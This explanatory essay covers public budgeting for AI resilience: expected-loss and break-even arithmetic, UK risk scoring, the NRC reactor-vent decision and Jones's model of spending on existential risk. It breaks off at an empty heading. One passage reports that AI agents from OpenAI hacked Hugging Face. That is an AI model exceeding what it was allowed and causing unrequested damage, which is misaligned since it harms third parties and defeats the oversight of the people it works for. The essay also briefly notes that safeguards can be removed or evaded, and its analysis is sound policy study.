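# How governments decide whether to fund AI resilience when the threat is judged remote

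## What AI resilience measures are and how public money reaches them

AI resilience measures are the things a government buys and the laws it passes so that society can withstand, contain and recover from harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include a reserve of antibiotics that officials keep partly in case someone makes a pathogen with AI's help, a control room whose staff can run a power grid by hand, and a team that knows how to switch off a data centre.

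AI resilience measures cost money every year, whether or not the emergency comes. The officials who must find the money often think the emergency is unlikely, distant, or unproven, and they also have to pay for hospitals and roads. They decide partly by calculation and partly by procedure, since several groups must approve a proposal before anyone spends anything.

The term "AI resilience" is new, and people use it loosely. UK searches for it rose 4,500% within a year, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026).

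### Resilience and safety

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines resilience as a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. It illustrates these four abilities with cyberattacks. Stronger log-in checks help an organisation resist an attack. Disconnecting infected machines while backup systems carry on the essential work helps it absorb the attack. It recovers by rebuilding its computers from copies kept offline, and it adapts by reporting what happened so that others can fix the same weakness.

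Resilience measures differ from work to make an AI model itself safe, which developers do by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering hazardous material out of its training data, or testing it before release. A rough test for resilience is whether a measure would still help if all of the model's own safeguards failed, as a vaccine reserve would and a refusal filter would not. The distinction is less clear for "resist" measures, where Bengio and colleagues also list audits of AI systems before deployment, which many people would classify as safety work. It is clearer for measures aimed at withstanding, containing and recovering.

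The case for treating resilience separately is that safeguards fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It makes societal resilience a fourth pillar, beside risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and control, because growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. The clearest example is open-weight models, where anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model (its weights). Users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the model, so any remaining protection has to come from society.

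Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Some procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-made content are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI risks in particular, and many of the examples Bengio and colleagues give come from emergencies unrelated to AI.

Measuring a country's existing resilience is also hard. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of indicators and tries them on Australia. It separates coping capacity, the resources that help in the immediate aftermath of a shock, from adaptive capacity, the longer-term policies that reduce the danger. The trial found some specific gaps, including in stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies. But without an agreed standard of adequate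 resilience, it was hard to judge whether Australia was resilient enough. A ministry that lacks such a standard will struggle to explain what another $100 million would add.

### A stockpile, a backup and a shutdown capacity

Stockpiles are the most familiar of the three measures. Governments can hold vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment in case of a biological attack, and these supplies work the same way whether or not AI was involved. AI affects how likely an attack is. Casper and Mindermann write that models have outperformed PhD-level experts on some biochemical benchmarks, and that developers distribute these capabilities with safeguards that users can consistently get around.

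A backup replaces something that has stopped working. According to ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of about two to three hours in early September 2026. Businesses that had built AI into their daily operations lost part of those operations during the outages. Dependence on AI is also growing in critical infrastructure, where a failure would do more damage. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they are learning to safeguard against its risks. For these operators, the backup is an older or manual way of running the same service.

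Emergency shutdown capacity is the legal power, equipment and practised staff that a government needs to stop an AI system or a data centre quickly. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, explains why legal power alone isn't enough. Firefighters may have clear authority to cut the electricity to a burning building, but a data centre runs many customers' systems at once, and its design makes it difficult to pick out the one that needs to be stopped. Unless responders and operators have prepared together, he argues, working out what to switch off could take too long. Turning off the whole building instead would cut off every other customer, some of whom may be running critical services.

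### Three meanings of "remote"

Officials call a threat remote for three quite different reasons.

Officials may understand a threat but think it unlikely in any given year. One example is a month-long failure of all the big AI providers at once. Short outages have overlapped, as they did in September 2026, but an official could reasonably put the yearly chance of a month-long one very low.

They may think it distant. Casper and Mindermann note that AI companies already use their own models throughout their organisations, including to develop new ones, and that this might in future speed up progress beyond what societies can manage. An official could accept all of that and still place the moment fifteen years away, past the end of any spending plan. (How imminent it is remains an open question on the Singapore researchers' own list.)

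Officials may also call a threat remote because they think it unproven, with evidence too poor to support any rating. The standard example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary for lawyers, repeats Bengio and colleagues' caution that experts differ widely on how likely this is. An official who calls loss of control remote in this sense means that she has no probability estimate she could defend, not that the probability is low.

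It's easy to treat "unproven" as if it meant "improbable", but the two are very different. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### Expected loss and the break-even probability

Pricing an uncertain threat usually starts with the expected loss, which is the probability of the event multiplied by the loss it would cause. An emergency that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion has an expected loss of $1 billion a year.

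A protective measure removes some share of that. Call the yearly probability p, the loss L, the share of the loss that the measure averts e, and the measure's yearly cost C. On average the measure saves p × e × L a year. It just repays its cost when that saving equals C, which gives the break-even probability:

p* = C / (e × L)

Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and would avert 10% of a $1 trillion loss, saving $100 billion if the emergency happens. It breaks even if the annual probability of the emergency is 1 in 1,000 ($100 million divided by $100 billion). On these terms, the measure is worth buying if the true probability is higher.

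The answer moves a great deal with the inputs. Here is the break-even probability for the same $100 million a year:

| Loss if the emergency comes | Measure averts 1% | Measure averts 10% | Measure averts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 1 (every year) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The estimate of e may be less reliable than the estimate of p, though people argue mostly about p. If hardly anyone has tested resilience measures against AI emergencies, an official choosing between 1% and 10% for e is close to guessing, and that choice alone changes the threshold tenfold.

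The size of the loss matters just as much. Jackson is mainly concerned with emergencies well below catastrophe, costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. At $10 billion per emergency, the measure above would need one every ten years to pay for itself. He also thinks such accidents will be normal in a world full of AI agents (systems that act on their own). If he is right, officials should replace the probability in the formula with the number of emergencies they expect per year, and even modest losses can justify the spending.

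The calculation works differently for each of the three kinds of remoteness. If a threat is improbable, officials have an estimate of p and can compare it with p*. If it is distant, p is near zero now and higher later, so money spent today brings no benefit for some years. A measure that costs $100 million a year and starts twenty years too early wastes $2 billion. Waiting is sensible in that case, provided that the warning will be longer than the time it takes to build the measure. If a threat is unproven, there is no agreed p. The formula can still help, because officials only need to decide whether p is above or below p*. But if experts' estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 and p* is 1 in 1,000, officials can't use the formula to decide whether to fund the measure.

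The formula also leaves out a good deal. It values everything in money, and it treats a small chance of ruin as no worse than steady, small losses with the same average.

### From risk assessment to renewal

A measure isn't funded just because a calculation favours it. Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators keep a way to run without AI, in case their AI systems become untrustworthy, and he concedes that maintaining this fallback alongside the automation may have real costs. Suppose an energy ministry wants to fund one for the national grid. The old control equipment would be kept in working order, and enough engineers would practise running the network by hand every year. The scheme has to get through roughly six steps to receive public money, though governments differ in what they call the steps and how they order them.

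Governments start with a risk assessment. Analysts list the emergencies that could strike the country, usually in a risk register, and score each for likelihood and impact, though the scoring rules vary. A grid failure caused by AI may get a low likelihood score and rank low on the list. If analysts find the evidence too thin to score, they may leave the failure off the list. Omission is worse than a low ranking for a scheme to prepare for such a failure, because officials plan and budget from the list.

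Planners then settle the planning assumption, which covers how large an emergency to prepare for, how long it will last, and whose job it is. A scheme can be dropped at this stage even if nobody denies the threat. The September outages lasted two or three hours, and planners who take them as their model will prepare for a short interruption. Engineers who can run the grid by hand for a month will then seem unnecessary. Plans also cover a limited number of years, so planners tend to leave out distant threats at this stage.

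In the business case, the ministry compares the scheme's costs and benefits with those of the alternatives, including doing nothing, and finance officials check the calculations. A scheme to address an improbable threat fails if the threat's probability is too low for the expected benefits to cover the costs. If the threat is unproven, the ministry has no probability to put in the calculation, and a finance official with ten other proposals whose figures are complete can easily reject the scheme.

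Next the legislature must make an appropriation, a grant of money that usually lasts one year. Even a sound business case can fail at this point, because legislators weigh the scheme against spending that voters will notice before the next election, and few voters will notice that a blackout ended early.

If the funding is approved, the ministry buys the equipment and trains the engineers, and then has to keep paying for upkeep. This upkeep is easier to cut than the purchase was to refuse. A purchase produces something visible, and a supplier wants the contract. When upkeep is cut, the control desks are still in the room, and only a drill or a real emergency would reveal that nobody remembers how to use them. The government saves money this year, while any harm will probably fall to a later government. Each year without an emergency also makes the scheme look unnecessary.

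Upkeep is also harder to fund because it has to be approved every year, while the purchase has to be approved only once. If a scheme had a 90% chance of surviving each annual budget, and each decision were independent, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten in a row. Real budget decisions aren't independent, so the actual odds will differ, and some programmes do last for decades.

After ten or fifteen years, the equipment is obsolete, the grid has changed, and the AI systems are nothing like the ones the planners had in mind. To renew the fallback, the ministry has to start again with a new risk assessment, and if there has been no emergency, it has little new evidence that the fallback works. Casper and Mindermann make the general point that building resilience benefits from repeated practice but offers few occasions for it.

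### Making companies pay

A government can keep most of this off its own budget by creating a legal duty. Parliament could require grid operators to maintain manual control and to prove in a yearly drill that it works. The operators would pay for this and would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers.

The economic argument for such a duty is that companies won't pay enough for resilience voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers bear only part of the cost of the risks they create. The benefits of resilience are also spread widely, so each party has reason to let others pay. Jackson adds a weakest-link problem, which scholars raised about infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A firm may see no point in protecting itself if trouble can still reach it through a less careful firm in the same network. A duty that binds every firm removes that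 reason for not investing in protection.

Liability law and insurance are softer versions of the same idea, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to limit it. They may be weakest where the threat is most remote. Jackson recalls the worry after 2001 that insurers would stop covering terrorism because they couldn't judge the type or scale of future attacks, and he sees similar uncertainties with AI. Several large AI companies have also made voluntary commitments under the European Union's non-binding code of practice for AI, agreeing to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities.

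Officials who impose a legal duty on companies to prepare still have to justify it, and the companies will reply that the threat is improbable, distant or unproven. The main advantage of a duty is that it makes measures easier to maintain, because it typically stays in force until legislators repeal it, whereas an appropriation lapses unless they renew it. Even so, somebody has to inspect the drills, and a government looking for savings can cut the inspectors. Some measures also have no obvious company to charge. It's hard to say, for example, which firm should buy a whole country's antibiotics.

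### Four positions on what to buy

There are four main views on how to choose resilience measures. Some people think governments should spend in proportion to a threat's assessed likelihood, so unlikely threats would get little money. Others see the spending as insurance and would pay to limit the worst outcome even when its probability is very low or unknown. Advocates of all-hazards planning would buy capacities that are useful in many emergencies, such as stronger biosecurity, which Jackson argues would help against natural disease even if AI-made pathogens never appear. Those who favour prevention would spend the money on keeping AI from causing an emergency, because they doubt that any stockpile or backup would be much use once people had lost control of AI.

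## The case for spending in proportion to assessed likelihood

People who want likelihood to set the budget start with what else the money could buy. A ministry that pays $100 million a year for a team to contain runaway AI systems can't spend that money on flood defences or ambulances, and people drown and have heart attacks every year. American officials value small reductions in many people's risk of death at about $10 million per life saved, a figure called the value of a statistical life. At that value, the team has to save an average of ten lives a year to justify its cost. Engineers can use records of past floods to test whether a flood barrier would save enough lives, but no such records exist for AI takeovers.

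Supporters of proportionate spending also worry that a threat whose probability nobody can estimate could be used to justify any sum. Suppose an emergency would kill all eight billion people, a measure would certainly prevent it, and the government values each life saved at $10 million. If the yearly probability is one in a million, the measure saves an average of 8,000 lives a year and is worth $80 billion annually. If the probability is one in a billion, it saves an average of eight lives a year and is worth $80 million annually. No evidence about AI could distinguish between those two probabilities, so an advocate can defend almost any budget by choosing a probability that supports it. Advocates for every other unproven catastrophe can do the same, and a ministry will struggle to refuse them once it has funded one such request.

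People who favor spending in proportion to likelihood usually mean in proportion to expected loss, which depends on how bad an emergency would be as well as how likely it is. The careful ones also ask how much of that loss a measure would prevent per dollar. On these terms, protection against an improbable threat can still merit funding if it is cheap.

### Low priority is not denial

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the British official Jonathon Ellison told the audience that "the immediate challenge is not runaway AI" (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Ellison, who directs work on national resilience at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the challenge was to become resilient enough for a faster-paced environment while still dealing with the problems of old systems. The week before, hackers linked to Iran had attacked water utilities in at least 12 American states,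 and the officials on the panel agreed that hackers don't need AI to exploit weaknesses like those at the utilities.

Ellison was ranking threats, and he didn't claim that AI was harmless. He also told the conference that the stakes were "way, way higher than they were before".

President Trump went much further the next month. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay on September 12 urging slower AI development, and the heads of several rival companies had agreed with him. Trump replied on September 14 that the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world is a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, but the executives' motives don't show how likely a takeover is.

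The difference matters for a budget. If the threat is a hoax, its probability is zero and no protective measure is worth buying at any price. If the threat merely ranks low, a cheap measure may be worth buying now, and an expensive one may become worth buying when the evidence changes. (Trump was answering a call to slow AI development. He wasn't rejecting a resilience budget, though a department that wanted one for loss of control could hardly expect his remark to help.)

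Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, gave a different reason for restraint on the same panel as Ellison. He accepted that AI needs some guardrails against "immense danger", but thought the greatest risk was that America would lose its lead in AI while trying to reduce smaller risks. Whatever its merits against regulation, this argument has little force against resilience spending, because keeping a water plant able to run by hand doesn't slow down an AI company.

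### How the UK scores a threat

The argument about priorities depends on the quality of the ratings behind it. The UK is a useful case because it publishes much of its method. Officials compile a classified National Security Risk Assessment and release a public version, the National Risk Register. The *National Risk Register 2026*, published on July 14, 2026, covers 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios.

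The government department responsible for each risk first writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the emergency, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Experts from outside the department challenge the scenario, and the department then scores its impact and likelihood, each from 1 to 5. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services.

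The likelihood score is the chance that the scenario happens within a fixed window. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the window is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because malicious threats can change faster. The two columns on the right convert the official bands into yearly chances.

| Score | Chance within the window | Yearly chance, accidents and natural hazards | Yearly chance, malicious acts |
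|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1 in 18 | Over 1 in 7 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 | 1 in 40 to 1 in 7 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 40 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 1 in 2,500 | Under 1 in 1,000 |

Officials give a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 4 for likelihood and a 5 for impact. They rate a national power failure as unlikely but catastrophic, and still list it among the country's most significant risks. So a low likelihood score doesn't by itself stop officials from treating a threat as significant.

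The scale is least informative for remote threats. An accident with a 1 in 3,000 chance of happening each year scores 1, and so does one with a 1 in 3 million chance. If each would cost $1 trillion, the expected losses are about $330 million and $330,000 a year. An official who wanted to spend in proportion to those figures couldn't get them from the register.

Some critics think the rules shut AI out altogether. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the assessment excludes emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, but the two-year limit no longer applies to every risk. It did in 2019, when, according to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, each extra point of likelihood also meant a tenfold increase. In 2023 the Cabinet Office, which runs the assessment,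 moved accidents and natural hazards to five years. The two-year limit now applies only to malicious risks, which would include a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen but presumably not an AI system that escapes its operators by accident.

The 1-in-100,000 floor is harder to check. The published scale has no lower limit, since its bottom band covers anything under 0.2%. Officials may apply a floor when they decide which risks enter the classified assessment, but the public guide does not show whether they do.

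### What the chronic label does to AI

AI has no likelihood score of its own in this system because the government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. Climate change and antimicrobial resistance are in the same category. An acute risk, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, has a clear beginning and needs an emergency response.

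Calling AI a chronic risk makes some sense, because many of its effects build up slowly and it's hard to give a five-year probability to "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence". The label doesn't mean that officials think AI is unlikely to cause harm, but it does affect planning. Earlier official guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, told departments to write the scenario for a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a period of time. Such a scenario has no clear starting point, so planners can't easily use it to work out how many engineers to have on call, or for how many weeks.

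Since 2023 chronic risks have had a separate process. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis*, first published in July 2025, covers 26 of them. AI still reaches the main register indirectly, because departments must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones. The 2026 guide gives the example of AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Officials who want money to defend against AI-assisted hacking can therefore point to a scored risk, which is harder for those worried about loss of control. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether loss of control would enter the next register, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that AI was already there as a chronic risk. He added that the science and technology department's own AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

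Loss of control has not been rated alongside floods on the national scale, which is a problem for anyone who wants to spend in proportion to likelihood. Its low place in the budget is therefore no evidence that officials judged it improbable.

The House of Lords committee had argued in 2021 that officials put too much effort into forecasting separate emergencies and too little into general preparedness. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee, "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer," a remark a member repeated in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). The committee asked for a five-year window with yearly reassessment. It also wanted a 15-year assessment for chronic risks, low-likelihood risks and the most significant risks, and a target for resilience spending, because it believed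 the Treasury's practices discouraged long-term prevention.

Ministers agreed with much of this in principle. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), they accepted many of the proposed changes to the assessment and promised further work on the spending target, but named no figure. They refused to require infrastructure operators by law to publish audited continuity plans, arguing that departments already encouraged such plans. The government adopted the longer window in 2023, and the 2025 analysis of chronic risks partly provides the 15-year view.

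The astronomer Martin Rees, who sits in the Lords, agrees with the proportional view that limited resources call for a more rigorous assessment of which scenarios are most probable. But in the 2023 debate he wanted officials to look perhaps 20 years ahead, because some threats are growing every year. His examples, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, were engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks. The reform doesn't fully address his concern, because officials still score malicious risks, including deliberate releases and attacks, over two years.

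### What discounting does to a distant loss

Even an official with a good 20-year forecast would mark down the losses in it. Governments discount future benefits because people generally prefer to have things sooner, because later generations will probably be richer, and because money not spent today could earn a return elsewhere. At a yearly rate r, a loss averted in t years is worth

present value = loss / (1 + r)^t

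At an annual discount rate of 3.5%, averting a $1 billion loss 30 years from now is worth about $356 million today, but at 7% it is worth about $131 million. A measure that costs $200 million now and will certainly avert the loss therefore passes a cost-benefit test only at the lower rate.

The UK Treasury's standard discount rate is 3.5% for the first 30 years and lower after that. American regulators are expected to report results at both 3% and 7%, under White House guidance from 2003. The Biden administration replaced those rates with 2% in 2023, and in January 2025 Trump ordered the 2003 guidance restored. A $1 billion benefit 30 years away is worth $552 million today at 2% and $412 million at 3%, so a change of president in the United States can change the value of a distant benefit by a quarter or more without any new facts about the threat.

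Discounting also gives officials a reason to wait. If a backup would cost $400 million whenever they built it, paying for it in 25 years would cost about $169 million in today's money at a 3.5% discount rate. Waiting saves money if the emergency is at least 25 years off and the backup can be ready in time.

Discounting probably explains little of the neglect of AI. Raising the discount rate from 3.5% to 7% cuts the present value of a benefit 30 years away by a factor of 2.7, which is small compared with the disagreement over how likely the emergency is. The rate hardly matters for anyone who expects trouble from AI within five years.

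### Filters for American reactors

Between 2012 and 2015, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether to require protection that its own calculation didn't justify. During the Fukushima accident of 2011, operators couldn't work the vents for relieving pressure inside the reactors' containment structures, the shells meant to keep radioactive material in. The United States had 31 boiling-water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments, and the NRC ordered reliable vents for them in March 2012. The order didn't settle what the vents should do once the fuel had melted.

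The NRC's staff sent the commissioners their answer, *Consideration of Additional Requirements for Containment Venting Systems for Boiling Water Reactors*, on November 26, 2012. They compared two upgrades. The first was a stronger vent that would keep working in a severe accident, at about $2 million per reactor, but would release radioactive material as it relieved the pressure. The second added a filter to catch most of that material, and cost about $15 million per reactor plus $60,000 a year to run.

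Their best estimate was that the kind of accident in which either would help had a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening at any one reactor each year, or about 1 in 1,600 across all 31 reactors.

The NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, an enclosure to the staff's paper, sets out how the staff valued the harm a filter would avert. Weighting for the chance of an accident, they estimated that a filter would reduce the radiation dose to people living within 50 miles by 8.2 rem a year. At $2,000 per rem, this was worth $16,400 a year, or $290,000 over the 25 years left on the average reactor's licence, discounted at 3%. They added $19,000 for workers' health, $600,000 for property outside the plant and $430,000 for the plant itself. The total benefit was about $1.3 million per reactor, against a cost of about $16 million.

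To allow for uncertainty, they repeated the sum with accidents ten times as frequent. The bottom row below is simple arithmetic on their figures.

| Per reactor, over 25 years | Stronger vent | Vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
| Harm averted at 1 accident in 50,000 years | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
| Harm averted at 1 accident in 5,000 years | $7.8 million | $13.4 million |
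| Accident frequency needed to break even | 1 in 19,000 years | 1 in 4,200 years |

The filter lost money even at the higher frequency. The staff recommended it anyway.

Their first reason was that the estimate of harm was unreliable. In their main example, an accident did $850 million of damage outside the plant, but a more pessimistic simulation put the economic cost at $33 billion. At the original accident frequency, that change alone would raise the averted property damage to $11.6 million per reactor. The staff's pessimistic estimate for public health, with each rem valued at $4,000, adds another $5.6 million and brings the benefits just above the cost.

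The calculation left out the staff's other reasons for fitting filters. If the core of a Mark I reactor melted, the containment would probably fail too (an earlier study of one plant put the chance at about 75%), and a filter would add an independent barrier. It would also help operators control hydrogen, which had exploded at Fukushima, and fewer people might have to leave their homes. Most other countries with such reactors had fitted filters or planned to. NRC rules allow staff to weigh such factors alongside the calculation, and the staff concluded that together they justified the cost.

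The opposing case was respectable because these reactors have many ways of getting water to the core, which made a meltdown less likely, and earlier studies had found their overall risk of a large release comparable to that of other designs. The staff replied that a long loss of power, as at Fukushima, would disable many of those cooling systems at once.

The commissioners were evidently uneasy about overriding the calculation. They asked the staff for a list of NRC precedents in which qualitative factors had justified a requirement that the numbers didn't support. In March 2013 a majority rejected the recommendation to order filters, according to Beyond Nuclear (2014), a group that campaigned for them. The commissioners instead ordered the stronger vents and gave the staff a year to evaluate other options, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Delays Action on Vent Plan, Directs Staff to Study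 Options*. The staff eventually changed their minds, and Three Mile Island Alert, another campaign group, complained that they now considered a filtering rule "not necessary". The commissioners dropped the rulemaking in August 2015, and the filters never became compulsory.

The stronger vent had also failed the cost-benefit test. On the staff's best estimate, its costs exceeded its benefits by $1.25 million per reactor, but the commissioners ordered it anyway. The vent would break even if accidents were 2.6 times as frequent as the staff's best estimate, and the filter if they were 12 times as frequent. The staff had treated a tenfold error as possible. Whether or not the commissioners reasoned this way, of the two measures they ordered only the one that broke even within that range.

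### When estimates differ a thousandfold

The NRC could do this because its staff had examined individual plants, built standard risk models and arrived at a range of error they could defend. Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI offers nothing similar, since experts' timelines for it differ by orders of magnitude. (A dispute about when powerful AI will arrive isn't quite a dispute about the yearly chance of an emergency, but uncertainty about the first feeds into the second.)

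If one group of experts puts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, the two ends of the earlier range, a finance ministry might average the estimates. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, because the higher estimate mostly determines it. The geometric average, which assumes both estimates are off by the same factor, is about 1 in 3,200. A measure that breaks even at 1 in 1,000 would therefore be worth funding under the first method but not the second. Both methods have serious defenders among people who combine forecasts, and an official who chooses between them in effect decides whether to fund the measure.

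She might instead count the threat as zero until somebody produces a defensible number. This is simple and protects the budget from other invented probabilities, but zero is also invented, and it's lower than either group's estimate.

Spending in proportion to likelihood works better when new evidence is arriving. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. An official who spends this way should raise her estimate of the chance that AI agents will cause damage nobody asked for, and move some money accordingly. The incident is much weaker evidence about a permanent loss of control, so she should change that estimate less. The UK has made this kind of revision easier, at least on paper. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK government (2025) described a new "dynamic" assessment that lets officials re-evaluate risks more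 often, and promised to review the scoring method from late 2025.

It also announced a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to assess the country's ability to respond to a broader range of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues want a similar assessment for AI, without any likelihood ranking. Their trial can't yet show that this works better. They rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, none more than twice, and they treat the resulting order as tentative.

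So a ministry can't ignore probability, and even a very wide range of estimates is useful. A measure that would avert 10% of the $1 trillion loss is worth $1 million a year to the experts who say 1 in 100,000, and $1 billion a year to those who say 1 in 100. Both groups should therefore agree to pay for the measure if it costs less than $1 million a year, and to reject it if it costs more than $1 billion. The lower sum might cover a written plan, a contact list and a regular exercise. Most of the AI resilience measures that governments argue about cost something in between, and for those the ministry needs either better evidence or another reason to fund them.

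## The case for paying to insure against the worst outcome

A homeowner may pay $1,500 a year for fire insurance even though the insurer expects to pay out only $1,000 a year on the average policy. The homeowner accepts that average loss because losing the house would hurt far more than losing the premium. Some people want governments to treat an AI catastrophe the same way and pay for protection without waiting for a good estimate of the probability, since nobody can buy protection after the catastrophe has happened.

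Economists who argue for this kind of insurance usually begin with a more modest claim. They say a catastrophe could kill so many people that even a government that pays no premium for safety, and counts only average costs and benefits, should spend much more than governments do now.

### The price of a one-in-a-million chance

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life mostly from wages. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year, 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million, and on average one of them dies, so the estimated value is $10 million.

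Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies this value to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States, which is about $85,000. The average person could not pay that out of one year's income, but it buys protection for all the years they have left. Spread over 10 or 20 years, it comes to between 5% and 10% of income a year, before accounting for how well the protection works.

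The same calculation works for a much smaller reduction in risk. If a programme cuts the chance that everyone in the United States dies by one in a million, it saves an average of 340 lives in a population of 340 million. Those lives are worth $3.4 billion, or $10 a person. This figure is better supported than the $100,000, because officials derive the value of a life from people's choices about small risks, and few workers have ever put a price on a 1% chance of death.

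It is hard to know whether a programme reduces the chance of an emergency by one in a million. It would do so if the emergency had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and the programme prevented it one time in a hundred, but nobody could confirm either number by observation.

The figure of $10 million a life is also open to challenge. Gans reports in *I think we will be ok* that the economist Judy Chevalier, at a conference where Jones presented his work, used society's spending on asteroid protection to infer a value of about $750,000 a life. At that value, the one-in-a-million programme is worth $255 million. But her calculation shows what governments have been willing to pay, and people who favour insurance think that is too little.

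### How Jones sets the budget

Jones imagines a typical person who divides an income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk from AI. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and either kills everyone or passes. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of life, and β discounts it because it comes later. Spending reduces consumption today and raises the chance of being alive to enjoy the future. Future generations count for nothing in the basic version.

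Jones assumes that spending lowers the risk with diminishing returns:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly the removable risk falls as spending rises. In his central case, the risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk to 0.75%.

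The best budget is the one at which the last dollar spent on protection does as much good as the last dollar spent on everything else. In symbols, u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V. Jones rearranges this into a more useful form. If s is the share of income that goes to protection, then

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption, about 180 for an average American. Jones uses figures he considers low for the other two, 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, and gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

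His full solution gives much higher shares. In the central case, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how his answer changes when he varies one input at a time. It also gives the range he uses for each input in his simulations.

| Input | Central value | Range in simulations | Best yearly share of GDP at a lower value | Best yearly share of GDP at a higher value |
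|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% | 8.3% (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% | 5.9% (at 20%) | 20.8% (at 80%) |
| Share of removable risk that one year's GDP removes | 50% | 0–99% | 7.2% (at 20%) | 12.5% (at 80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million | 8.3% (at $5 million) | 20.2% (at $15 million) |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5–20 | 16.9% (at 5) | 10.2% (at 20) |

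Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he gave some weight to a future generation as large as the present one, the average rose to 18.4%, and the best budget was at least 1% in 84% of simulations. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even for people who care only about those now alive. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion.

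An official who thinks the risk is remote should look closely at the simulations in which the best budget was zero. On Jones's central figures, that is the result once the risk over the decade falls below about 1 in 420. Only one in twenty of his simulations uses a risk below 1 in 1,000, so they hardly test beliefs like hers. The model supports heavy spending on a risk of about 1%, which is small but not remote by the standards of a risk register.

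### A problem with the units

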